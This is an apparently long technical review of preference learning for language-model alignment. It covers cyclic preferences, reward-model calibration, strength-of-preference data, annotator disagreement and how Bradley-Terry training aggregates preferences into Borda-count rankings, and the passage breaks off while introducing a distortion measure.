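Cyclic preferences conflict most directly with a single score. For example, annotators might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. This can happen if a different quality decides each comparison, with A more accurate than B, B clearer than C, and C warmer than A.

No scores can reproduce these choices, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. To find the best approximation, call the three gaps g₁ = r(A) − r(B), g₂ = r(B) − r(C) and g₃ = r(C) − r(A). They always add up to zero. When a choice goes against a gap of g, the loss is larger by exactly g than when it goes with it, as the table of losses shows for a gap of 1 (1.313 against 0.313). Since 40% of choices go against each gap, the expected loss for one pair is

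−log σ(g) + 0.4g

If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the 0.4g terms cancel in the total, leaving the sum of −log σ(g) over the three gaps. Because −log σ(g) curves upward, this sum is smallest when the gaps are equal. The gaps add up to zero, so if they are equal, each must be zero. The best fit therefore gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

A developer would have trouble noticing the failure, because the average loss of 0.693 is close to the 0.673 that a perfect model of these annotators would reach. The result also depends on how often each pair appears. If comparisons of A and B are ten times as common as each of the other two kinds, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last. It predicts annotators will choose A over C 54% of the time, although they choose C 60% of the time.

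General preference models avoid the problem by scoring pairs of responses instead of individual ones. A function U(A, B) takes both responses, and the probability of choosing A over B is σ(U(A, B)). Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, point out that Bradley-Terry is the special case in which U is A's score minus B's. Without that restriction, U can be 0.405 at every step of the cycle, which gives the correct probability of 60%.

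Such a model predicts choices but does not identify the best response, and in a cycle there is no best response. Nash learning from human feedback addresses this by treating training as a game between two policies, with a KL penalty on both. It seeks a policy whose responses do as well as possible against the strongest opposing policy. In the symmetric cycle, if the starting model writes A, B and C equally often, the trained policy does too. Ordinary RLHF with three equal scores gives the same result, so the better predictions would not change the policy here. The two methods can produce different policies when the cycle is asymmetric or the starting model writes some responses more often than others.

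Koriyama and Liang find the game too pessimistic because it is designed for a worst-case opponent. Their alternative starts from one response and repeatedly draws a new one, favoring those that people would prefer to the current one. They prove that when preferences are nearly free of cycles, both methods begin close to an RLHF solution in which each response's score is its average advantage over the starting model's responses. This score is related to the Borda count from voting theory. The main correction for cycles comes in the second step. Comparing responses jointly can also take more computation than scoring them separately. Ranking 16 candidates takes 16 separate scores, but 120 pairwise judgements if a network must read every pair.

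Whether modelling cycles is worth the extra work depends on how common they are, and the usual datasets are badly suited to measuring this. HH-RLHF has only two responses for each prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. InstructGPT's rankings cover more responses, but a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if at least three annotators each rank the responses in random order, the probability of a cycle in the majority's preferences approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Random order is an extreme assumption because it means that people have no preferences in common. Even then, when three annotators rank three responses, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%, produce a cycle.

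Most of the direct evidence concerns the choices of language models, which matters because developers now use models to produce many labels. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that earlier research found such judgements "frequently intransitive", meaning that they form cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models and found fewer cycles in more capable ones, with a correlation of −0.67 on questions from the website Quora. Some cycles arose because models favored whichever option was in a particular position. When the researchers excluded models with a strong position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60 on the Quora questions and to −0.25 on GDPval, a set of professional tasks. The GDPval correlation was too weak to distinguish from chance.

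Cycles can arise without anyone being confused. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains a model's cycles as a mixture of several orderings, each internally consistent. Pooling different people's choices can create cycles in the same way. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) deliberately produced cycles from UltraFeedback's ratings by changing the criterion between pairs, for example from honesty to helpfulness. The resulting test sets, of 216 to 363 cases, show that changing the criterion can create cycles, but they don't measure how often annotators change it.

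None of these studies reports how often people's preferences among a chatbot's answers form cycles, so whether general preference models are useful in practice remains an open question. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) offers a way to investigate it by splitting a set of preferences into a part that scores can explain and a part made of cycles. To apply this method to a chatbot, a developer would need people to compare every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt.

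### Do the predicted probabilities hold up?

Reward-model calibration is how closely the choice probabilities a reward model predicts match how often people make those choices. A developer can check it without labeling any pair more than once, by taking new pairs whose scores differ by about 1 and counting how often the annotator chose the higher-scoring response. If the model is well calibrated, that should be about 73% of the time.

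Bai and colleagues checked this on a held-out 35% of their data. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was very well calibrated. One trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident, meaning that annotators preferred the higher-scoring response a little more often than it predicted. They took this as a reason to use the score as a reward. If a policy's score rises within the range they tested, people similar to the annotators should prefer its responses at a predictable rate.

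Bai and colleagues report that calibration gets worse at higher scores, and that accuracy fell on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold. Two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores, and even a perfectly calibrated model would make more mistakes on such pairs, so the drop in accuracy alone isn't evidence of miscalibration. They mention this explanation, and add that excellent responses are scarce in the data and hard to tell apart.

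Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. Both reward models gave the policy similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. It was over-confident about the responses the policy had learned to write, even though it was well calibrated on ordinary responses.

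Later measurements usually report the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group predictions of similar probability, find the difference between the predicted and observed frequency in each group, and average the differences. *RewardUQ* found errors typically below 0.10, or ten percentage points, for models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Small models mostly predicted probabilities near 50%, and their more extreme predictions were slightly over-confident. These results come from RewardBench, a test in which each pair has one designated better answer, so they show how often a model is right at a given level of confidence, not how often people would choose each answer. The researchers also chose their training settings partly for good calibration.

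*WildReward* (2026) reports an error below 3%, but only after rescaling the gaps with a formula fitted to half of the test data. Its reward model was trained to predict grades on an ordered scale, not on binary pairs. The result suggests that a simple adjustment can make gaps usable as probabilities, but it is weak evidence about whether Bradley-Terry training produces usable gaps without one.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the one correct response among four. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, where a small slip can ruin an otherwise good response. The results are hard to interpret because the appendix defines the probability of each response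 as its raw score divided by the sum of all four, whereas the Bradley-Terry approach would first raise e to the power of each score. Adding a constant to all four scores changes the probabilities under the appendix's formula but not under Bradley-Terry, so if the experiments used the formula as printed, they did not measure the probabilities that the models had learned to predict.

Calibration measures only average accuracy, so even a perfectly calibrated reward model can be wrong about individual pairs. Suppose a model predicts 73% for a large group of pairs. For half of them, 95% of people choose the same response, and for the other half, 51% do. The average is 73%, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but its prediction is wrong for every pair. The model that gave equal scores to all three responses in the cycle would also be perfectly calibrated if we count each comparison in both directions,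 as *RewardUQ* does, because it predicts 50% for every pair and the observed frequency is exactly 50%.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a stricter standard for a collection of reward models. For each pair of responses, the share of models that score one response higher must match the share of annotators who prefer it. Checking this for a given pair requires labels from several people.

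## Strength of preference, which a binary label omits

Suppose one judge labels every comparison consistently and without error. In one pair, the responses are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake in one of them. In another, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. The judge picks the better response both times, as nearly everyone would. The dataset gives the two choices equal weight, although avoiding dangerous advice matters far more than avoiding a spelling mistake.

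Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use this example in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* to argue that developers collect the wrong kind of data. Binary labels are ordinal feedback, which records only which response is better. Cardinal feedback also records by how much, on a scale that is comparable across prompts. Making the scale comparable is the hard part, because a judge might grade each pair by what one could expect of an answer to that prompt and so call both corrections "much better".

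### Why order alone cannot choose between models

Training rarely improves everything at once. Suppose model A avoids giving dangerous advice on one prompt, while model B has slightly better spelling and style on two others. B is better on two of the three prompts. In Whitfill and Slocum's version of this example, A's improvement is worth 100 units and each of B's is worth 0.2, so A is by far the better model.

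No algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons can pick the developer's favorite model in every case, whatever the developer prefers and whichever models are available. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with the first model better on one prompt and the second better on the other. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their labels are identical, so any algorithm gives both developers the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the two datasets stay identical at any size.

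A binary label omits how large the score differences on one prompt are relative to those on another. Under the standard axioms of decision theory, a developer ranks models by the expected scores of their responses, summed over all prompts. Whitfill and Slocum show that two sets of scores give the same ranking of models only if they differ by one positive multiplier, shared by every prompt, and a constant for each prompt. The constants don't affect the ranking, just as they don't affect Bradley-Terry training. Stretching the scores for one prompt alone, by multiplying them by a larger number, changes the ranking of models, but ordinal labels are compatible with any amount of stretching.

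The KL penalty causes ordinary RLHF to make trades of this kind. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write the good and the bad response in both of the opening pairs, and the reward model scores the good response 3 points higher in each. With β set to 1, the ideal policy still writes the worse response 4.7% of the time, which is tolerable for spelling mistakes but not for dangerous medical advice.

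Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trades in a DPO run by tracking the loss on 100 held-out pairs. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. This is consistent with their account but doesn't prove it, because loss on held-out pairs can also rise when training generalizes badly or some labels are wrong.

### Queries as voters

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) use voting theory to reach a related conclusion. They treat a pretrained model as a fixed set of strategies for answering, such as replying directly or checking every step, plus a mechanism that assigns queries to strategies. Further training changes only the assignment. The strategies are like candidates in an election, and each query is like a voter who ranks them by how well they answer it. The model can't give every query its top-ranked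 strategy because it can't always identify that strategy in advance.

In their smallest example, the model cannot tell three queries apart, so it must use the same strategy for all of them. The table gives numbers for this example and for a second version in which strategy C is much worse.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C, first version | Strategy C, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
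| Query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Query 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Query 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total value | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

If a perfect judge compares every pair of strategies on every query, A wins four comparisons, C wins three and B wins two. RLHF in this setting amounts to counting wins (a voting rule known as the Borda count), so it selects A. That is the right choice in the second version but a mistake in the first, where C is nearly as good as the favorite on every query. The judge's labels are the same in both versions, so no way of counting them could select the right strategy in both.

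Zhao and colleagues then prove that, for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is some set of values for which the best achievable model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. They assume that queries greatly outnumber both the strategies and the categories into which the model can sort queries.

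For 100 strategies, the proof roughly works by dividing the queries into ten groups that the model cannot separate, each with a different favorite strategy. Under any algorithm, the trained model uses at least one of the ten favorites no more than a tenth of the time. The proof then sets that strategy's value at almost 1 for its own group and makes the other groups nearly indifferent, with every strategy worth about 0.01 to them. These values don't change any group's order of preference. Always using the neglected strategy would earn about 0.11 per query, while the trained model earns at most about 0.02.

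Zhao and colleagues think that careful reasoning is a real case of strategy C. A model that backtracks, stopping to check or revise its steps, may do well across many problems but look long-winded on each one it would have solved anyway. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of an annotator and gave it pairs of correct answers in which only one answer backtracked. With standard instructions, it chose the direct answer 78% of the time on a set of mathematics problems. On LiveBench, a broader test, it chose the direct answer 52% of the time and the backtracking answer 41% of the time. When they compared the shortest answer of each kind, it chose the direct answer 72% of the time on the mathematics problems and 56% of the time on LiveBench.

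These results support only half of the analogy. Backtracking loses many comparisons between correct answers, but the experiment left out problems where it turns a wrong answer into a right one. On those problems, an annotator who noticed the error would prefer the answer with backtracking. The judge was also a language model, so human annotators might have chosen differently.

### When choice frequencies carry strength

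Real annotators are less consistent than the judge assumed so far, and their inconsistency can be useful. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, we can calculate the score gap between two options from the share of wins. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove that comparisons can then replace numerical rewards. Their procedure compares a new behavior with a fixed reference many times, averages the results and inverts the formula to find the gap. It asks for comparisons only when the reward functions still consistent with the data give different scores to the new behavior. The learning algorithm needs no more trials than it would with true rewards.

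The proof requires that the developer know the formula that turns gaps into probabilities, and that the formula's curve never be flat over the range of possible gaps. Wang, Liu and Jin show that if either condition fails, the best policy can be impossible to identify. A perfectly consistent judge violates the second condition. Such a judge always chooses the better response, whether the gap is 0.1 or 100, so the developer cannot learn the strength of a preference from the judge's choices.

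Even with the right formula, choice frequencies are a poor measure of large gaps. If the gap is 7 for the spelling pair and 10 for the medical pair, annotators would choose the worse response about once in 1,100 comparisons for the spelling pair and once in 22,000 for the medical pair. A developer would need thousands of labels on each pair to see the difference, and public datasets usually have between one and five.

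The noise may also vary from prompt to prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) models the probability of a choice as σ(gap / q), where q measures how noisy judgements are on that prompt. A gap of 1 with q = 1 and a gap of 10 with q = 10 both give a probability of 73%, so choice frequencies determine only the ratio of the gap to the noise. A vague prompt with important consequences can produce the same frequencies as a clear prompt with trivial ones.

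Zhao and colleagues add a result about Bradley-Terry noise that at first seems to contradict Wang, Liu and Jin. They assume that annotators choose A over B with probability

u(A) / (u(A) + u(B))

where u is the value that the developer wants to maximize. Comparisons can then fail even more badly than before, by a factor that grows with the number of strategies itself. The usual formula has e raised to the power of each value in place of the value. This changes which information is missing. Under the usual formula, frequencies determine differences in value, and what they leave open is a constant for each prompt, which doesn't matter. Under the formula above, frequencies determine only ratios. If annotators choose A 99% of the time, A and B could be worth 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.0099 and 0.0001, and nothing in the frequencies tells a developer which prompt has more at stake.

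Both theorems can therefore be correct, and the disagreement is about how people's hesitation relates to what they value. Zhao and colleagues call the noise models behind Bradley-Terry mostly unverifiable. This criticism is fair for data with one label per pair, but it applies equally to their own formula.

### When order is enough

These impossibility results are worst cases. Zhao and colleagues choose the values in their proof after seeing what the algorithm did, so the proof does not show how much a typical developer loses. The problem also disappears when the model does not have to do worse on one query to do better on another. If the model in the three-query example could recognize each query, it would use A for the first two and B for the third, and earn 3. Ordinal labels would be enough to find that policy.

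Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. This is true when a system writes several answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. But the size of the gaps between scores also matters for a policy under a KL penalty and for any choice under uncertainty. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, give the example of choosing between a risky action that usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic and a safe action with a mediocre result. Knowing the order of the three outcomes is not enough to decide which action to take.

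Ordinal data can also contain more information about strength of preference than the opening example suggests. Suppose a judge prefers sound medical advice with five spelling mistakes to dangerous advice with none. This choice shows that the medical error outweighs the five spelling mistakes. A reward model that applies the same weights to every prompt can then assign a larger reward gap to a pair that differs only in the medical error than to a pair that differs only in the five spelling mistakes. Such comparisons are informative when a mistake's importance depends on features of the responses, but not when it depends on the prompt. For example, a wrong number matters more in an answer about a drug dose than in an answer to a quiz question, but binary comparisons can't reveal this because no comparison contains both prompts.

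### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum borrow a remedy from economics. Their labelers ranked the preferred response first, then entered their willingness to pay, the most they would be happy to spend to get that response instead of the other. Five labelers gave more than 25,000 such judgements on conversations from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. The labelers reported that stating an amount made each label take 6 to 10% longer.

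Training then minimizes the squared difference between the stated amount and the gap between the two scores. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough data this always finds the best available model, provided that utility rises in proportion to money. They also built cardinal DPO, a version of DPO based on the same principle. On held-out pairs, its mean squared error in predicting the amounts was 55.92% lower than DPO's.

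This shows that the amounts contain a pattern a model can learn. It is weaker evidence that binary labels omit something important, because cardinal DPO was trained to predict these amounts and ordinary DPO was not. Whitfill and Slocum also point out that the distribution of amounts across all pairs has a sharper peak than the logistic distribution in Bradley-Terry. But Bradley-Terry uses that distribution for the noise in repeated judgements of one pair, and does not restrict how gaps vary between pairs.

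Whitfill and Slocum's most direct experiment used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could also say which model they preferred overall. Over 401 trials, cardinal DPO, which uses strength of preference, favored the preferred model 90.3% of the time, and ordinary DPO, which uses binary labels, did so 83.3% of the time. The two methods chose different models in only 48 trials, where cardinal DPO was right 91.7% of the time and ordinary DPO 33.3%. The advantage may be somewhat inflated, because they piloted several designs and expanded the one with promising results.

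A second experiment replaced people with a reward model whose scores served as the true values. Cardinal DPO reached a 50% higher average score than DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Because the labels were exact, this result is closer to an upper limit than to what human labels would achieve. The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the human judgements.

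| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

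The results match the theory's prediction, with gains on important pairs and losses on style. However, most of the figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the paper gives no margins of error. The style figures equal six ninths and five ninths, so they may come from very few pairs. The results also depend heavily on β, which was 0.1 in this table. At 0.25, both methods favored the preferred response only 34.0% of the time. At 0.01, cardinal DPO did so 65.0% of the time and ordinary DPO 50.0%. The gain on Arena-Hard is 2.1 percentage points, or about 55% in relative terms. On tests of knowledge and truthfulness, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

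Willingness to pay also relies on assumptions. Labelers didn't actually pay, although Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding that stated and actual payments are usually not very different. Some labelers instead valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1, and the dataset combines both kinds of answer. To put labelers on a common scale, the method divides each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. This assumes that everyone saw a similar mix of trivial and serious pairs. A labeler who saw mostly medical questions would have those amounts scaled down. In a small check, the labelers agreed about 67% of the time, which is similar to agreement on ordinary binary labels.

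### Grades and margins

Graded labels such as "slightly better" are cheaper, and several developers already collect them. The best-known way to train on them is the margin loss, which *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on that family of models, applied to reward modeling:

loss = −log σ(gap − m)

The margin m is larger for stronger preferences. If a pair has a score gap of 1 and no margin, the gradient factor is 0.269. With a margin of 3 it is 0.881, so training keeps pushing the scores apart at gaps where the ordinary loss would push much less. In Meta's tests, the margin improved accuracy on clearly separated pairs, but it also drove scores toward two extremes, and larger margins strengthened this effect. Meta dropped the margin for its next generation of models because the improvement shrank as the amount of data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Secrets of RLHF in Large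 Language Models Part II* (2024) reports only minor gains from adding a margin to strongly preferred pairs, whose scores were already far apart, but a clearer benefit from adding it to all the data.

At NVIDIA, Wang and colleagues compared three losses on the same HelpSteer2-Preference labels. Accuracy on RewardBench was 91.5% with both the plain loss and the margin loss, and 92.7% with a scaled loss, which multiplies the plain loss by the grade. Scaling gives a strongly preferred pair more weight, as if it appeared two or three times in the data, but doesn't specify how far apart the two scores should be. Compared with the plain loss, the margin loss raised accuracy on safety from 90.5% to 94.6% but lowered it on reasoning from 97.9% to 94.8%.

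Khorasani and colleagues found that DPO with a fixed margin beat ordinary DPO on 54.8% of 800 prompts with an 8-billion-parameter policy, and on 50.6% with a 1-billion-parameter one. A method that also adjusts for response length and learns a scale for each prompt won on 65.3% of prompts with the larger policy. A reward model judged all these tests, and the learned scale may partly reflect other errors in the models used to estimate it.

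The gains may be modest partly because grades are still ordinal. Coding them as 1, 2 and 3 assumes equal steps, and the top grade covers everything from a clear improvement to a life-saving one. Grades may also measure how sure people are more than how much the difference matters. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same side in 34 of 46 cases where they had first said "much better", and in 17 of 29 where they had said "slightly better". This small sample suggests that people are more likely to repeat a choice when they gave it a strong grade.

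Khorasani and colleagues tested the same idea on HelpSteer3-Preference by checking whether the votes of some annotators predicted the vote of another. When the others agreed only weakly, the remaining annotator sided with them 96.4% of the time. When they agreed more strongly, the remaining annotator sided with them in all 3,929 cases. This perfect agreement is suspicious because filtering alone would produce it if NVIDIA removed pairs with widely scattered votes, as it did for HelpSteer2-Preference. Any pair in which one annotator opposed a strong majority would then have been dropped.

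Kaufmann and colleagues tested several measures of preference strength on a dataset with four annotations per pair. Their method ranks comparisons from strongest to weakest preference and trains the reward model so that the gaps between its scores follow that ranking. Ranking by the strength that annotators stated improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Ranking by agreement among the four annotators improved it by 3.0 points, and ranking by response time did not help. Agreement is useful for deciding which labels to trust, but it can't distinguish between the two pairs at the start of this section, because everyone agrees on both.

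### Ties and a few direct measurements

Explicit ties add information about small differences. *TODO* builds on a 1967 extension of Bradley-Terry by Rao and Kupper, in which a response wins only if it is ahead by more than a threshold c:

P(A wins) = σ(gap − c)

If c is about 0.41, two equally good responses each win 40% of the time and tie 20% of the time. *EmoPrefer* (2025) uses a simpler formula, in which each competitor has a positive strength s and the chance of a tie is t / (s(A) + s(B) + t). With t = 0.5, two responses of strength 1 tie 20% of the time, but two of strength 10 tie only 2.4% of the time, even though two excellent answers are often hard to tell apart. A threshold on the gap avoids this problem. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from modeling ties, but it had no human-labeled data that included them, which its authors considered too expensive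 to collect.

A tie option doesn't help with the opening example if the judge uses it only for responses that seem equally good, because the spelling mistake still decides the first pair. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling annotators to declare a tie unless one response is significantly better. The spelling pair would then be a tie, while the medical pair would still have a winner. The labels would no longer record small improvements, but they would give a rough measure of importance. Zhao and colleagues recommend this only for tasks where success is nearly yes-or-no.

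Zhao and colleagues see more promise in adding a few cardinal judgements to a large set of comparisons, for example by flagging especially poor responses or recording the size of some preferences. A result from voting theory shows that the loss factor stays below a fixed limit, however many strategies there are, if the number of such judgements grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. The theorem assumes that these judgements measure true value, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how to collect judgements that do.

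## When annotators want different things

A user asked a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed six factors to consider, in 356 words. The other said in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Annotators disagreed about which response was better, and perhaps none of them made a mistake, since some people like thorough answers and others like quick ones. Bradley-Terry training, however, treats their votes as noisy measurements of quality on a single scale.

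The pair comes from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, each labeled by four people. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined MultiPref together with NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 ratings. The creators of both datasets shared every annotator's answer, including the widely differing ones that NVIDIA had filtered out.

Zhang and colleagues looked for contested pairs, in which annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. These made up about 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

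### What people disagree about

To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. A pair can fall into more than one category.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Different readings of an unclear request | 20% | 22% |
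| Two refusals of different kinds | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors, including made-up facts | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that matters such as length, technical level and unclear requests influence over 75% of disagreements. They inferred these causes from the text and did not ask the annotators. When three of the researchers labeled the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6. The percentages are therefore rough, but errors clearly explain only a minority of the disagreement. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) also trace disagreement partly to prompts with more than one good answer, and argue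 that binary choices miss users' broader preferences.

Comparisons record only how people react to the responses they are shown. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when a survey asked them to instruct an AI model how to behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and no other value came up in more than 23%, but people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources or expert consensus, others wanted to hear all sides, and a few wanted facts that "political correctness" might suppress.

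Respondents disagreed about other wishes. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behavior, 57% asked for it and 33% rejected it. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails (limits on what the model will say), 65% wanted them and 23% objected. Some people attached conditions, for example that a model should sound human only if the user asks. The answers averaged 40 words and recorded what came to mind first, so the half of respondents who didn't mention truth may still care about it. All the respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers.

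Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 conversations from the same project. Of the twelve responses that contained factual claims, nine had at least one error. In two cases the user picked the answer with the most errors. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they illustrate how a label can reward inaccuracy when the person choosing doesn't notice it.

### How decisive reward models are on contested pairs

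Ideally, a reward model would score two responses far apart when people agree on which is better and close together when they disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They trained one version on the majority's choice for each pair and another on every annotator's label. The table shows the average probability that each model assigned to the response it favored.

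| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Agreed tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Contested | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority choices was slightly more decisive about contested pairs than about pairs the annotators agreed on. Training on all the labels made it less decisive about both types and left almost no difference between them. A prediction of 66% is reasonable for a contested pair, since a three-to-one split is 75%, but the model made nearly the same prediction when no annotator opposed the majority. Such a model can still be well calibrated on average.

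Language models used as judges have the same weakness. On MultiPref, a model given a standard judging prompt chose a winner in 73.1% of pairs where annotators agreed and 73.8% of contested pairs. Replacing annotators with such a judge would therefore hide their disagreement without resolving it.

### How one score combines many people

The annotator's identity is hidden context, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove what Bradley-Terry training does with it. Given unlimited data in which every pair of responses is equally common, the learned scores rank responses by their Borda count:

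B(a) = average, over all responses b, of P(a chosen over b)

The probability averages over annotators and any other hidden context. The theorem holds because, where the loss is lowest, the wins that the model predicts for each response add up to the wins that response had in the data. Predicted wins rise with the score, so a response with more wins must have a higher score. A small penalty on large scores doesn't change the order. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO has the same effect. Relative to the starting model, it most raises the probability of the responses with the highest Borda count.

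Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot that asks its customers whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of customers come from richer families and lose 1 unit of value by seeing it, while the other 20% gain 10. Averaged over all customers, the gain is 2 and the loss is 0.8, so the chatbot should show the information. But 80% of the labels favor leaving it out. The best-fitting score gap is log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39, in favor of leaving it out, and it would be the same if the poorer students gained 1,000.

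Inconsistent choices can reveal how strong a single judge's preferences are, but they help less in a mixed group. If every customer follows a Bradley-Terry model with the utilities above, richer customers choose to leave the information out 73% of the time and poorer ones almost never do. Leaving it out still wins 58% of comparisons, and the gap shrinks to 0.34 but keeps its sign.

With three or more responses, the top-ranked one can be a compromise that few people strongly want. Shirali and colleagues imagine three groups of equal size comparing summaries of different lengths.

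| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value but the highest Borda count. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, it wins 50.3% of its comparisons, compared with 49.8% for each of the others. If they always choose the summary they prefer, and choose at random when indifferent, it wins 67%, compared with 42% for each of the others.

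The result can also depend on which responses the developer compares. In another of their examples, half the people value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response is best on average. It also has the highest Borda count when the third response, which is nobody's favorite, makes up 2% of the responses in the data. Raising that share to 4% gives the first response the highest count, and collecting more data of the same kind would not change this.

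Shirali and colleagues found similar behavior when they applied the formulas to a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. The Borda count ranked a middling answer first, the average over political groups was highest for "not at all likely", and a modest change in the mix of alternatives changed the Borda winner. The researchers estimated the utilities from the survey answers, so the result shows that realistic opinions can produce the problem, but it does not measure how often a chatbot's training data does.

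### When the ranking matches average value

A response's value to a given person can be written as its average value plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if the deviations for different responses are independent and follow the same distribution, provided that distribution is not too unusual. A normal distribution qualifies. The condition would hold roughly for a set of poems that all divide readers to the same degree. It fails for the grant information, which matters far more to some customers than to others, while other content affects everyone about equally.

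Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which the majority prefers the response with the higher average value in every pair, yet the learned scores still put some responses in the wrong order. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, however many it receives.

The error takes this direction because a response's Borda count equals its average percentile in people's own rankings, so a person's favorite response counts the same whether they find it life-changing or only slightly better than the others. This hurts the low-income students, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme wishes, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group "could be quite dangerous".

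Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count also lets people gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. With honest labels, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%, so B comes first. If the larger group starts choosing C over B, B's share falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A, that group's favorite, comes first. This takes coordination and a good guess about which responses are close rivals, and paid contractors have little reason to bother. Users have more reason to do it if they depend on the product they are giving feedback on, or want it to take their side on a political question.

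### How much average value can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put a number on the loss. A method's distortion is the ratio of the best average utility that any policy could give users to the average utility that the method's policy gives them, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and 2 means that users may get only half of what was possible. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses A over B with probability

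σ(k · (u(A) − u(B)))

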